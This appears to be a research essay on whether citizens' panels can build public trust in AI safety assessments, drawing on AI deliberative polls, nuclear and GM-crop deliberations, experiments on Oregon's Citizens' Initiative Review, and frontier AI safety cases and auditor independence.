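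The control groups help to rule out news and repeated questions as explanations for the changes, but not perfectly. In the 2023 forum, organisers drew both groups from people who had expressed interest, which is good practice. But only 39 per cent of those invited to deliberate took part, whereas 74 per cent of the control group completed both surveys. The people who gave up a weekend may have been more inclined to like AI. Dropout can be high in other polls too. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that only 271 of the 570 people in one poll's treatment and control groups completed the final survey.

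Participants may also have come to like AI by using it. The share of Americans in the 2023 forum who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 per cent before the event to 71.3 per cent after it. Someone who tries a chatbot for the first time and finds it useful has learned this without having to trust the organisers.

The details of the results are harder for the sceptic to explain. In 2023, the statement that gained the most agreement across the four countries was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. In the 2025 forum, participants rated 22 proposals on what AI glasses may capture, now or in ten years, and who should decide on their use at present. Average scores for nine of these changed by more than chance would easily explain, though with 22 tests one of the nine could well be a false positive. Seven of the nine changes were towards tighter limits, with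 less support for constant capture and for having no rules, and more for control by the wearer and for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules. The other two were greater support for letting people decide for themselves in private and for letting companies decide on use in workplaces and schools.

So participants do not simply adopt whatever would give the sponsor the most freedom. But Meta may be happy with glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to, since customers and bystanders would probably find them less alarming. A sponsor could exert its influence mainly by choosing questions to which every likely answer lets it keep selling the product, and these results provide no evidence against this.

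The organisers' view is also hard to identify. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) complains that a small group makes the rules for AI behind closed doors, which is not the industry's view. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also invited companies and researchers to a symposium in July 2026 on what drives people to adopt AI, and its invitation, *Understanding AI Adoption*, asked for papers on overcoming obstacles to adoption. A sceptic who decides what the organisers wanted only after seeing the results can make almost any result fit the theory.

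Organisers could make the theory testable by publishing the answers they would prefer before the event. In a stronger test, two organisers with opposing views, such as Meta and Soares's institute, would each write a briefing and choose witnesses, and volunteers would be randomly assigned to one of the two versions. If both groups ended up with similar opinions, the sceptic would be wrong. Until someone runs this test, the safest reading is that organisers and materials probably affect how participants feel about AI in general, but participants can still reject particular uses of it.

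### What each case measured

Organisers had good opportunities to measure trust in experts, because participants in the Stanford polls questioned panels of experts directly. Those in the 2023 forum rated the event at least 8 out of 10, but that rating does not measure trust, since people can enjoy a discussion without believing the experts.

In the table below, "change" means researchers asked before and after deliberation, "once" means they asked a single time, and "discussed" means the published summary gives topics or findings without figures. A dash means the accounts described above report no result. Only the Global Dialogues have figures on trust in companies or in anything close to experts, and those figures do not measure change. The column for trust in assessments is empty.

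| Case | Knowledge | Policy views | Trust in experts | Trust in companies | Trust in assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian poll, 2022 | Change (self-rated) | Change | — | — | — |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | Change | Change | — | — | — |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies, 2025 | — | Discussed | — | — | — |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | — | Discussed | — | — | — |
| Meta forum on AI glasses, 2025 | Change | Change | — | — | — |
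| Global Dialogues, 2025 | — | Once | Once (research institutions) | Once | — |
| Maryland survey, 2025 | — | Once | — | — | — |
| Harvard book talk, 2026 | — | Change (global priority) | — | — | — |
| Swiss, Snohomish and North Rhine-Westphalia assemblies | — | Recommendations | — | — | — |

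## Cases from nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Deliberations on older technologies have come closer than those on AI to asking citizens whether they believe experts' safety claims. Britain held a national debate on GM crops in 2003. In 2016 a South Australian citizens' jury considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste, and in 2017 a group of South Koreans voted on whether to finish building two reactors.

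### South Australia's jury on nuclear waste

A royal commission, a type of official inquiry, had recommended that South Australia import and store high-level nuclear waste as a business. Premier Jay Weatherill's government then put the idea to citizens. The second of two juries met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) gives its size as 328 members, though most other accounts give 350. Lyn Carson was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, the non-profit that designed the jury, so she was partly reviewing her own organisation's work.

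A citizens' jury in South Australia had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could take other countries' nuclear waste. Two-thirds of the jurors said it should not "under any circumstances", according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016).

Accounts differ on how many witnesses the jury heard. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* says more than 100, while the jury's own report counts 31 chosen witnesses and about 20 Aboriginal ones. Jurors had helped to name candidates, but the choice of witnesses was controversial. InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reported that the board overseeing the consultation had noted public criticism of the witnesses on economics. A political scientist who had been a witness called the process chaotic and biased.

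### How much of the refusal was distrust

The jurors' report cited economics, safety, lack of trust, and lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people, as reasons for refusing. The majority doubted that the government could build, run and properly regulate the site, according to SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal*. They also thought that forecasts of billions of dollars in income were "assumptions with little support".

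Nobody seems to have asked the jurors to rank these reasons, but distrust and objections of principle probably explain their refusal better than the safety evidence does. The jurors were invited to set conditions, so those who worried only about the rock could have asked for more drilling, and those who worried only about money could have asked for signed contracts first. Jurors who refused under any circumstances probably thought the state had no right to take the waste, or doubted that anyone would keep to the conditions, though some may simply have thought the risk too great.

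Safety and trust are also hard to separate here. A juror could believe an engineer who says a bunker several hundred metres underground can contain the waste, but doubt that this government would build it well or inspect it for long enough. A report could list that doubt under either safety or trust.

Much of the jurors' distrust formed before the first witness spoke. The government had sent out one-sided publicity during the wider consultation, and jurors arrived feeling that it was pushing the project on them. Some showed the facilitators examples of this publicity as proof that the outcome had already been decided, and Carson concedes that the publicity made this plausible. Activists had also attacked the royal commission's integrity, so speakers on the first day spent their time explaining how the commission had worked. They said too little about what the state would build, which weakened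 the jurors' later questions.

The organisers came under suspicion too. A rumour spread that newDemocracy's founder wanted a yes because of his energy interests. His family's company had invested in solar power and sold the investment in 2014, so any bias would more likely have favoured a no. The foundation decided not to correct the rumour, and a year later Carson was still unsure whether that was right.

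A group of opponents began wearing red dots on their name tags to signal no, and newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. This pressure may have added to the majority. But Carson estimates that only about 5 per cent of jurors, or about 16 people, arrived with strong views. More than 200 voted no, so most of the no votes must have come from people who were persuadable at the start.

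Weatherill first said the debate was not over. By the following year he was calling the plan "dead", according to a campaign article on linksunten. The opposition party had also opposed the plan, so the jury was not solely responsible for the outcome.

### South Korea's vote on two reactors

President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 promising to make South Korea nuclear-free. Two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, were already 28.8 per cent complete and had cost $1.4 billion. The country's nuclear regulator had approved their construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. The operator suspended work in July, and Moon's government set up a committee to run a Deliberative Poll on whether to finish them.

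The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and found 5,981 who were willing to take part. It drew 500 of them, balanced by sex, age and opinion of the reactors. Participedia reports that 478 came to the orientation and 471 stayed until the final vote a month later, a much lower dropout rate than in most of the AI polls.

Participants received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side made its own case. The case for the reactors came first in half the copies and second in the rest. A panel of experts checked the numbers but not the arguments. The two sides had agreed to print unresolved objections to each other's text as notes, but the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that the agreement was not kept. It said that supporters of the reactors had raised 19 objections to the opponents' chapter, of which two led to changes and five appeared as notes. The society is not neutral, but if its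 count is right, participants were not told about the other 12 objections.

On the final weekend, both sides gave presentations in four sessions. After each presentation, participants talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and each group agreed on one question for each side. For each question, the speakers had two minutes to answer, their opponents had two minutes to reply, and the speakers then had one more minute. With about 50 groups, answering every question this way would have taken more than eight hours per session, so most groups can't have heard a full answer to theirs. Many participants complained that they had too little time for discussion.

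In the end, 59.5 per cent voted to finish the reactors. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) gives the raw count as 275 to 196, or 58.4 per cent; the committee may have weighted the answers to match the population. Many people were undecided in the first of the four surveys. As they made up their minds, support for both sides grew, but support for finishing the reactors grew more. The committee's head said that members were "increasingly convinced" by the case for finishing them and that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*).

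Power Magazine reports that 53.2 per cent of participants wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted no change and 9.7 per cent wanted more, so they did not simply side with the nuclear industry. At least one in eight must have wanted to finish these two reactors but use less nuclear power overall. That is a sensible position for someone who thinks that the reactors are safe enough and that abandoning them would waste a lot of money.

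It is less clear what the participants thought of the safety claims. They rated safety as the most important consideration, with an average of 6.7 out of 7, and a majority then voted to build. Most of that majority presumably believed the reactors would be reasonably safe, but a rating of importance does not measure belief. A participant could have cared a great deal about safety, remained unsure who was right about it, and voted to build because the country needed the electricity. The committee said a stable power supply was a prime reason for the result, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

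Kim and Yim argue that the last presentations influenced some answers in the final survey. Participants could write down what the government should do after either decision, and a surprising number mentioned compensation for local residents. The earlier materials had hardly touched on this, but an opponent of the reactors had spoken about residents' suffering just before the survey. This explanation is plausible, but many of the answers have a simpler one. People in the area had expected jobs and money from the reactors, and most of the requests for compensation concerned what to do if construction stopped. The paper also does not show that the speech changed anyone's vote.

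Moon accepted the result two days after the committee announced it, although it contradicted his election pledge, and asked his supporters to accept it too. He still promised to build no more reactors after these, which was consistent with the participants' other answer.

### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

The British debate, by contrast, was open to anyone. Six regional events led to between 400 and 700 local meetings, and the public sent in about 37,000 feedback forms, according to the Open University. The organisers also ran ten "narrow-but-deep" focus groups with members they selected, to check what they heard at the open meetings.

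Malcolm Grant, who chaired the official body behind the UK's GM debate, agreed that people at the open meetings were better informed than the average person and called this inevitable, according to a news report reproduced in GMWatch's *UK GM debate tense start*. They were also more likely to have made up their minds. A small group with strong views can become the majority at an open meeting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a town of 1,000 strongly oppose GM crops, and that half of them come to a meeting along with 5 per cent of everyone else. The meeting will have 50 strong opponents and 45 other people.

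More responses would not correct the bias that arises when people choose whether to fill in a form. A random sample of 37,000 people would have a margin of error of only half a percentage point, but the margin of error does not measure that bias.

At the start, the selected groups were less hostile to GM crops and less sure of their views than people at the open meetings. As they learned more, their doubts tended to harden, although they also saw more merit in some uses, such as medicine. The organisers took this as a sign that the wider public would come to hold views similar to those of people at the open meetings if it looked into the subject. The official evaluators, who also ran a national survey, were more sceptical and concluded that outright opposition was probably less common than the debate had made it seem.

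As they learned more, people in Norway's Deliberative Poll became more supportive of AI in public services, while people in these groups became more doubtful about GM crops. Learning about a technology evidently does not always move opinion in the same direction, so companies should not assume that education will increase support. Neither result shows that people had learned enough to judge well, since strong opponents of GM food in a later study felt well informed but scored badly on a science quiz.

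Participants in the British debate also voiced mistrust of the government and large companies. That mistrust might have caused their opposition, but British survey data suggest that people may distrust GM regulators because they dislike GM food.

### How the three compare

| | South Australia, 2016 | South Korea, 2017 | Britain, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | A state government that seemed to favour the project | A president who had pledged to stop the reactors | The national government |
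| Was the decision open? | Yes, but many jurors doubted it | Yes, and the president followed the result | In principle, but many thought the debate came too late |
| Could participants call experts? | Yes, in part | No, each side chose its own | No |
| Was trust measured? | Distrust appears as a reason in the report | No reported measure | Mistrust was a theme of the discussions |

In both nuclear cases the citizens chose the opposite of what their government seemed to want. This counts against the suspicion that deliberation moves people towards the view of whoever pays for it. But these are only two cases, and they are well known partly because the results were surprising. The organisers in South Australia were also separate from the government, and some jurors may have voted no because they resented being pushed.

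Critics accused both governments of rigging the process. In South Korea, they said that halting construction before the deliberation pressured participants to vote against the reactors. In South Australia, they said that the jury was there to manufacture consent. After the jury said no, newDemocracy's director, Iain Walker, said that these critics should "eat their words". If the jury had said yes after the same six days, critics could have cited the government's leaflets, and Walker would have had much less evidence to answer them with. Honest organisers can't count on an unwelcome verdict to prove their honesty, so they need safeguards that outsiders can check before anyone votes.

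Letting jurors help choose the witnesses did not produce that confidence in South Australia. The jury's size and the rushed timetable make it hard to say whether the idea failed or the organisers carried it out badly. Carson now thinks newDemocracy should have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, each with its own witnesses, before bringing them together. If all seven had reached the same conclusion, it would have been hard to blame the result on the choice of witnesses.

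The Korean participants had better reason than the British to think their answer mattered. Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, compare two Korean deliberations on nuclear policy and argue that participation works better when people think the government might accept the outcome. Two cases can't establish this, but if true, it would help explain why so few of the 478 participants dropped out.

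The largest gap is in the last row of the table. newDemocracy said it would count the South Australian project as a success if the wider public looked back and thought, "That was fair enough", but Carson's review reports no attempt to find out whether they did. Rowe et al. (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework*, which draws on the evaluation of the British debate, observe that organisers rarely have such processes evaluated and that the evidence is generally poor when they do.

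### Which lessons apply to AI

Anyone who convenes a mini-public on AI should expect members to arrive with opinions already formed. If a government or company has spent the previous year promoting AI, members will have seen the publicity, and it will affect how they read the briefing. A balanced briefing can't fully make up for this, as the South Australians found. The commissioner could at least stop campaigning before the invitations go out, and the oversight panel could tell members on the first morning who is paying for the event and what the funders stand to gain. The panel could also correct false rumours about the organisers, which would look less self-serving than a denial from the organisers.

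The Korean sourcebook is a good model for a briefing on AI, except that checking only the numbers would leave out most of the dispute about AI risk. A panel can confirm a test result but not a forecast that agents might seize the internet. For forecasts, it would be more useful to print each side's objections next to the other side's text and have someone neutral make sure both sides comply.

A government also has to be able to carry out the assembly's decision. Moon could restart the reactors, and Weatherill's government could drop the waste plan. No government outside the United States and China has comparable control over the development of the most advanced AI systems, so an assembly in Belgium or Ireland that voted for a worldwide slowdown would probably be disappointed. It would do better to consider something its own government controls, such as which tests an AI system must pass before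 a hospital can use it.

The Korean result is the least likely to carry over to AI. Participants were judging two more reactors in a country that had run them for decades, under a regulator that had already approved these two. A long operating record can put an upper limit on the risk. If a type of accident has not happened in n years of operation, a standard rule puts its rate below about 3/n a year, with 95 per cent confidence. For a hypothetical record of 600 reactor-years without a major accident, the limit is 3/600, or one accident per reactor every 200 years. For an AI model used for six months without an accident, the limit is 3/0.5, or six a year, which is almost no help to a juror.

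A popular AI model may hold millions of conversations in a week, so a record of its small, frequent failures builds up quickly. But that record is little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe that would happen at most once, and the developer may replace the model before a longer record exists. Reactor designs, by contrast, change slowly enough that the last decade's record is still relevant.

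Most countries also have no regulator that licenses advanced AI models as nuclear regulators license reactors. This makes members of an AI jury more like the South Australians, who had to judge a site that did not exist and a government that had never run one. Organisers could learn more than South Australia did by asking each juror three questions before and after deliberation: whether the experts are right that the system can be made safe, whether the developer would do what that requires, and whether anyone would catch the developer if it did not. A juror who answers yes, no and no has accepted the science but rejected the project, which organisers could not learn from a vote alone.

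## Experiments on whether the wider public follows a citizens' panel

Even South Australia's unusually large jury included only about one in 5,000 of the state's people. A mini-public can change a whole population's beliefs only through spillover, its effect on people who did not take part.

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) explains how a panel might influence the wider public. Most voters are too busy to study a complicated policy. If they learn that a group of their peers has spent several days on it, they can treat the group as a "trusted information proxy", much as the public relies on a jury in court. They would then be using the panel's conclusion to estimate what they would have concluded themselves if they had had the time and heard the witnesses.

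A panel's vote helps a member of the public estimate how she would have voted had she taken part. In South Korea, 59.5 per cent of participants voted to finish the two reactors. A Korean who saw herself as a typical participant could infer that she would have had about a 60 per cent chance of voting to finish them. That is a weak reason to change her mind, and a 90 per cent vote would have given her a much stronger one.

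People whose views are not typical can better judge whether a panel's evidence would have persuaded them by looking at the members who started out agreeing with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of a panel's 100 members end up believing an AI safety assessment, but only 9 of the 30 who began as sceptics do. A sceptic who sees only the overall result will put her own chance of being persuaded at 60 per cent, when 30 per cent is a better estimate. Organisers who survey members at the start could publish the final vote broken down by starting opinion.

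### The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregonians vote directly on some laws, and a state commission picks a few of these ballot measures for a Citizens' Initiative Review. A non-governmental organisation draws 20 to 24 registered voters by lot, balanced to resemble the electorate. Over four or five days they question neutral experts and campaigners from both sides. They then write one page setting out the key facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure. The state prints this page in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

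Gastil and colleagues pooled experiments on 13 of these reviews, held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon and four other states. In the month before each election, they randomly varied what voters read and then asked whether claims about the measure were true. They scored the 10,872 voters' answers on a scale from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one.

Reading the panel's page raised scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, which means about 57 per cent of readers did better than the average non-reader. Scores improved on 12 of the 13 measures. The gain in percentage points is less clear. Gastil and colleagues write that 44 per cent of non-readers and about 60 per cent of readers chose the right answer, but they also describe the gain as about 10 points, or 23 per cent. A 23 per cent increase on 44 is 54, so the gain was probably nearer 10 points than 16.

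On the measures that allowed a comparison between the panel's page and the official voter guide, 50 per cent of people who read only the page answered correctly, against 44 per cent of those who read only the guide. In another set of comparisons, 60 per cent of those who read both answered correctly, against 49 per cent of those who read only the guide.

Of the 69 claims with enough data to test, voters' accuracy rose significantly on 33 and fell significantly on three. The three falls are weak evidence that the page misled people, because chance would produce about two significant falls in 69 tests even if the page had no effect. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the improvements remained significant and none of the falls did.

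Democrats and Republicans learned roughly the same amount. *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports that in some cases the people who learned most were those whose party or earlier attitudes should have made them resist. A panel can evidently teach people facts that do not suit their side. But Gastil co-wrote all the research described here on these reviews, so a replication by researchers with no connection to him would be useful.

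### Do readers trust the panel or just read the page?

These gains don't prove that voters treat the panel as a stand-in for themselves. The relevant facts are on the page in plain language, so a reader could learn them without caring who wrote it.

*Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics* (Mar and Gastil, 2021) found that the panels improved voters' knowledge and swayed some votes, largely regardless of how much voters trusted them. On average, voters were either unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Gastil and colleagues found some evidence that a related kind of trust matters, since voters with more faith in discussion between ordinary people learned more from the page, but the difference was modest.

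According to *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics*, voters of colour trusted the panels more than white voters did. But *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics*, which analysed 13 panels, found that racial and ethnic minorities gained slightly less knowledge, and that differences in faith in deliberation did not explain the gap.

Three experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic better isolated the panel's influence. Researchers showed people expert information that corrected common misperceptions, and people were more likely to accept it when a mini-public had endorsed it. The samples totalled 2,168 Americans and 1,125 people in Ireland. Saude (2025) cites this research as a reason to think that a mini-public can make expert corrections more persuasive, but describes the evidence on communicating mini-publics' results as limited and mixed.

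A correction that explicitly stated that scientists agreed was as effective as the panel's endorsement. On Covid, one sentence about scientific consensus could therefore replace a panel at almost no cost. AI experts disagree too much about catastrophe for anyone to honestly write an equally strong sentence, so a panel might be more useful there. It would also be more dangerous, because its endorsement would probably make an AI safety claim more believable even if the claim was wrong, whereas the pandemic researchers had good reason to think the information they asked people to accept was correct.

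### Opinions about policy

People can learn facts from a panel without adopting its recommendations. Boulianne (2017), in *Mini‐publics and public opinion*, tested whether hearing about a mini-public changes people's opinions, using two telephone experiments with 400 randomly dialled people each. It changed support for some policies but not others. If half of each sample heard about the mini-public, each experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, so it could easily have missed smaller effects on the other policies.

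*Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* is more optimistic, concluding that panels may be an economical way to inform people's policy attitudes with evidence and argument. The cost per person could be low, since any number of people can read one panel's report. But a report competes with everything else people hear about the subject, and experiments usually leave that out.

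Experiments also tend to simplify what a panel produces, often describing an imaginary panel with one clear recommendation that the government accepts or rejects. Real panels mostly give advice, and often make many proposals. Someone who reads that a panel approved an AI system has a simple cue to follow, but she would have more to work out if the panel approved the system for hospitals, rejected it for policing and asked for more tests.

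### Legitimacy and trust in government

A person can think a decision was fair without agreeing with it. According to Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling Up*, governments have turned to mini-publics partly because of worries about declining political legitimacy. In Boulianne's experiments, people who had heard about a mini-public reported feeling more strongly that citizens can understand and influence politics (political efficacy). She takes this as a sign that mini-publics make the political system seem more legitimate.

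A panel loses much of this advantage if its members do not resemble the public. In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann ran an experiment with 1,308 people and found that involving a mini-public could make a decision process seem substantially more legitimate. Even minor biases in the panel's make-up substantially reduced this gain, and larger ones could remove it.

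People who accept an invitation to a real panel tend to be more politically engaged than average and to have firmer views, which is a serious problem for organisers. Organisers who admit this may lose the legitimacy they hoped to gain, but a critic may find out if they hide it.

Mar and Gastil found that specific information about how panels worked did not make them seem more legitimate. One result even suggested that people trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both sides, perhaps because the mention of partisan witnesses reminded them of ordinary politics. Safeguards such as balanced testimony are still worth having, but publicising them may not raise trust.

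### When a government ignores the panel

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate was a group of 150 people chosen by lot. President Emmanuel Macron promised that its recommendations would go forward "without filter", but his government accepted 10 per cent of them intact, modified or watered down 37 per cent, and rejected the other 53 per cent.

An online experiment in Belgium with 3,102 people tested how a government's response to a citizens' panel affects the wider public's support for the political system. Support was higher when the government adopted the panel's recommendations than when politicians decided without a panel, and lowest when the government did not adopt them. A government that expects to reject a panel's advice may therefore be better off not asking for it. Promising in advance to accept everything would be worse still, since people would also resent the broken promise.

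A reader may also dislike what the panel decided. Strong ideological views seem to make only a small difference to how people see panels in general. Each extra point of ideological polarisation on a seven-point scale is associated with a fall of about 0.1 points in a mini-public's perceived legitimacy on an 11-point scale. People at opposite ends of the polarisation scale would therefore differ by only about 0.6 points in how legitimate they consider a mini-public.

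That average is weak evidence of how people react when a panel rejects their own position. The Oregon research shows that people can learn unwelcome facts from a panel, but it is easier to accept that a ballot measure would cost more than they thought than to accept a verdict against their side. Someone who is sure that AI companies are reckless could read that a panel found a company's tests adequate and decide that the company must have picked the witnesses. The verdict would then lower her trust in the panel without raising her trust in the tests.

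### How far an effect reaches

Experimenters make sure that participants read about the panel, but most of the public may never hear of it. Many people do not know what a mini-public is. The average effect on a population is the effect on those who hear about the panel multiplied by the share who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of people hear of a panel on AI and that hearing of it raises their trust in a safety assessor by 4 percentage points. The average change is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points.

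| Share who hear of the panel | Effect on those who hear | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 points | 0.2 points |
| 30% | 4 points | 1.2 points |
| 30% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 80% | 4 points | 3.2 points |

An ordinary poll is too small to detect a rise of 1.2 points reliably. If about half the public trusts the assessor, the formula for comparing two groups gives a required sample of about 27,000 people in each of two polls, one before the panel and one after. The panel could therefore have worked as intended on everyone who heard of it without producing a detectable change in ordinary national polls.

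The effect also depends on what people hear. Suppose two-thirds of the 30 per cent hear the verdict and gain 4 points of trust, while the other third hear only that the panel was rigged and lose 6. The average change across the public then falls to (0.2 × 4) − (0.1 × 6) = 0.2 points. South Australia's organisers had to deal with such rumours among their own jurors, who could at least ask them questions.

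Oregon's review reaches an unusually large share of voters because the state sends them the panel's page in a pamphlet just before they vote. Gastil and colleagues say that over 40 per cent of Oregon voters seek it out. If 40 per cent read it and gain about 10 points on factual questions, the average gain across the electorate is about 4 points. The true figure could be lower, since people may skim the pamphlet at home, and those who choose to read it may already know more than the people in the experiments did. A panel on AI would not appear in the pamphlet unless AI was on the ballot, so its organisers would have to rely on news coverage or pay for publicity.

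In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, Van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 and found tentative or mixed evidence for most kinds of spillover. They count lasting effects on participants as spillover, so not all 60 studies concern the wider public. But they did find some consistent signs that panels can affect people who don't take part. Later experiments have added more evidence that panels can spread knowledge than that they can raise trust.

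### The missing experiment on AI safety

None of these experiments tested how the public responds to a panel's verdict on AI safety. To do so, researchers could give everyone the same one-page summary of an outside body's safety assessment of an AI model, and randomly vary what else they learn:

| Version | Added information |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Independent experts found the assessment sound |
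| 3 | A panel of citizens chosen by lot found it sound |
| 4 | A panel of citizens chosen by lot found it inadequate |
| 5 | The same as version 4, but the government approved the model anyway |

Comparing versions 1 and 3 would show what the panel's approval adds, and comparing 2 and 3 would show whether people give more weight to their peers than to experts. If version 4 lowered trust by more than version 3 raised it, a panel would be risky for an assessor that wanted to be believed. Comparing 4 and 5 would show how much trust is lost when the panel is ignored. Participants would rate the assessment, the assessor, the developer and the government separately, because a panel's rejection could lower trust in the developer while raising trust in the panel.

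To detect a three-point difference reliably, researchers would need about 22,000 people in all, or about 13,000 if they also asked everyone's opinion beforehand.

The experiments would also need real panels, since invented ones would deceive thousands of people about the safety of an actual model, which would be better avoided. Two juries could each examine two assessments, one sound and one with a serious flaw that experts had found but the juries had not been told about. At the OECD's average cost, the juries would add about €134,000. If they accepted the sound assessment and rejected the flawed one, the public would have some reason to follow them.

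## Trust in safety assessments apart from trust in developers

Jurors can accept or reject a safety assessment only if someone has written one they can follow. One kind of assessment is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case about cyberattacks.

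### What a safety case contains

The developer starts with a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". To support it, the developer has to show that the system would not make attackers more dangerous when they use familiar methods, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these claims rests on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on evidence such as test results.

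One of the smaller claims is that if the system made a new kind of attack possible, the developer would notice and take the system offline within seven days. This is true if monitoring detects every new attack within a day, staff then update the safety case within five days, and they take the system offline within one more day. Critics look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, such as evidence that past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks or that people have ignored shutdown procedures because of pressure to keep a system running.

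The argument for the seven-day claim has seven components. If all seven have to be true and they are independent, a reader's confidence in the whole is the product of her confidence in each. To be 95 per cent confident overall, she has to be about 99.3 per cent confident in every component. If she is 90 per cent confident in each, her overall confidence is 48 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3 per cent on questions about how people will use a new technology, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

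This arithmetic also penalises thorough work. If a developer writes down an assumption that a rival left unstated, the added component lowers the calculated confidence. A reader who compared two safety cases by their overall figures might therefore choose the one that left more unstated. Barrett and colleagues agree with the method's designers that its figures are better for comparing versions of an argument than for measuring how far to trust it.

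A layperson can't do much with the number or check most of the evidence behind it, but she can find out whether anyone outside the company looked for defeaters and whether the developer answered the ones they found. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Engineering standards set how much checking is enough for cars and aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for the most advanced AI, so developers had to decide for themselves.

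### Explaining a safety case to the public

Most of Barrett and colleagues' advice on communication is for the executives who decide whether to release a system. They suggest a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far outside reviewers agree, and the numerical confidence. For the general public, they also advise explaining technical terms in plain English and assuming that people will misunderstand technical information unless it is explained well. They want organisations to test their explanations in randomised trials, and to keep the people who wrote an explanation out of its evaluation.

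They recommend giving the chance of harm rather than the chance of no harm, because patients are more willing to take a drug described as having "a 90 per cent chance of no side effects" than one described as having "a 10 per cent chance of side effects". It would be better to give the public both figures, because a sceptic who noticed that an assessor had chosen the wording for its effect would have reason to doubt everything else in the document.

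The "sentencing statement" may be the most useful idea for laypeople. In it, the evaluator explains why she believes her judgement is sound, how she looked for doubts and what evidence would prove her wrong. Many people could notice if that evidence later appeared in the news, whereas few could check a confidence figure of 95 per cent.

### Trustworthiness before trust

An organisation that publishes safety assessments will want people to trust them, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls the aim of having more trust misconceived. In an earlier lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), she argues that an audit is worth having only if it helps people tell who is trustworthy. She points out that investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and put their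 children at risk of measles.

In O'Neill's account, an audit should give the organisation a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence that they can use. Many systems fail at the second task. Hospitals protect themselves from lawsuits with consent forms that patients can't understand, and these forms don't help anyone decide whether to trust the doctor. Simplifying the evidence can also mislead people. A league table that counts exam passes is easy for parents to read, but it treats every subject as equally hard, so they can draw the wrong conclusion about a school. An AI company could make either mistake, by publishing a 200-page safety assessment that hardly anyone can follow or a green tick that leaves out the important information.

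O'Neill observes that trust fell in the decades when Britain and other countries made institutions more accountable, and she suspects this was partly because nobody could use the evidence. That is possible, but much else changed over the same period. Trust may also have fallen because audits uncovered real wrongdoing, in which case it was better that trust fell.

She also calls the empirical study of trust "largely a distraction". This goes too far, because nobody can tell whether the public's trust matches an assessor's reliability without measuring both. But she is right that a poll cannot show that an assessor deserves trust, and that reliability is harder to measure than public trust.

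### What a layperson can check

A person who can't follow a safety case can still ask five questions about whoever wrote or reviewed it:

- Who chose the assessor, and who pays? An assessor who wants the developer's business next year has a reason to be lenient.
- What could the assessor see? Someone who tests only the public version of a model will miss problems in how the company uses it internally.
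- Does the assessor publish bad results as well as good ones?
- Can the assessor stop a release? If not, does the company at least have to reply in public?
- What is the assessor's record? It should include problems that the assessor found and others later confirmed, and any system that the assessor passed and that then failed.

Suppose, for example, that 80 of every 100 models are safe, and a careful assessor passes 95 per cent of the safe ones and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. She will pass 76 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, so a reader who learns that a model passed should be 95 per cent confident that it is safe.

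Suppose the developer can hire up to three such assessors, who make their mistakes independently, and publish only a favourable report. An unsafe model then has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, so a reader who sees a favourable report should be only 89 per cent confident that the model is safe, even though every assessor was as careful as before. If the developer instead hires one lenient assessor who passes 99 per cent of safe models and 90 per cent of unsafe ones, a pass should raise the reader's confidence from 80 per cent to just 81.

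Assessors are rarely fully independent or fully captive. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) found that audit designs vary widely across finance, the environment and health. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw on nine auditing regimes to ask whether governments should audit advanced AI themselves, leave it to private auditors, or do both. A government auditor doesn't depend on the developer for business, but its superiors may want the country to win a race against China, so it is fair to ask who pays public auditors too.

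Good answers to all five questions would not prove that an assessment is right, because an independent assessor with full access can still get a hard case wrong.

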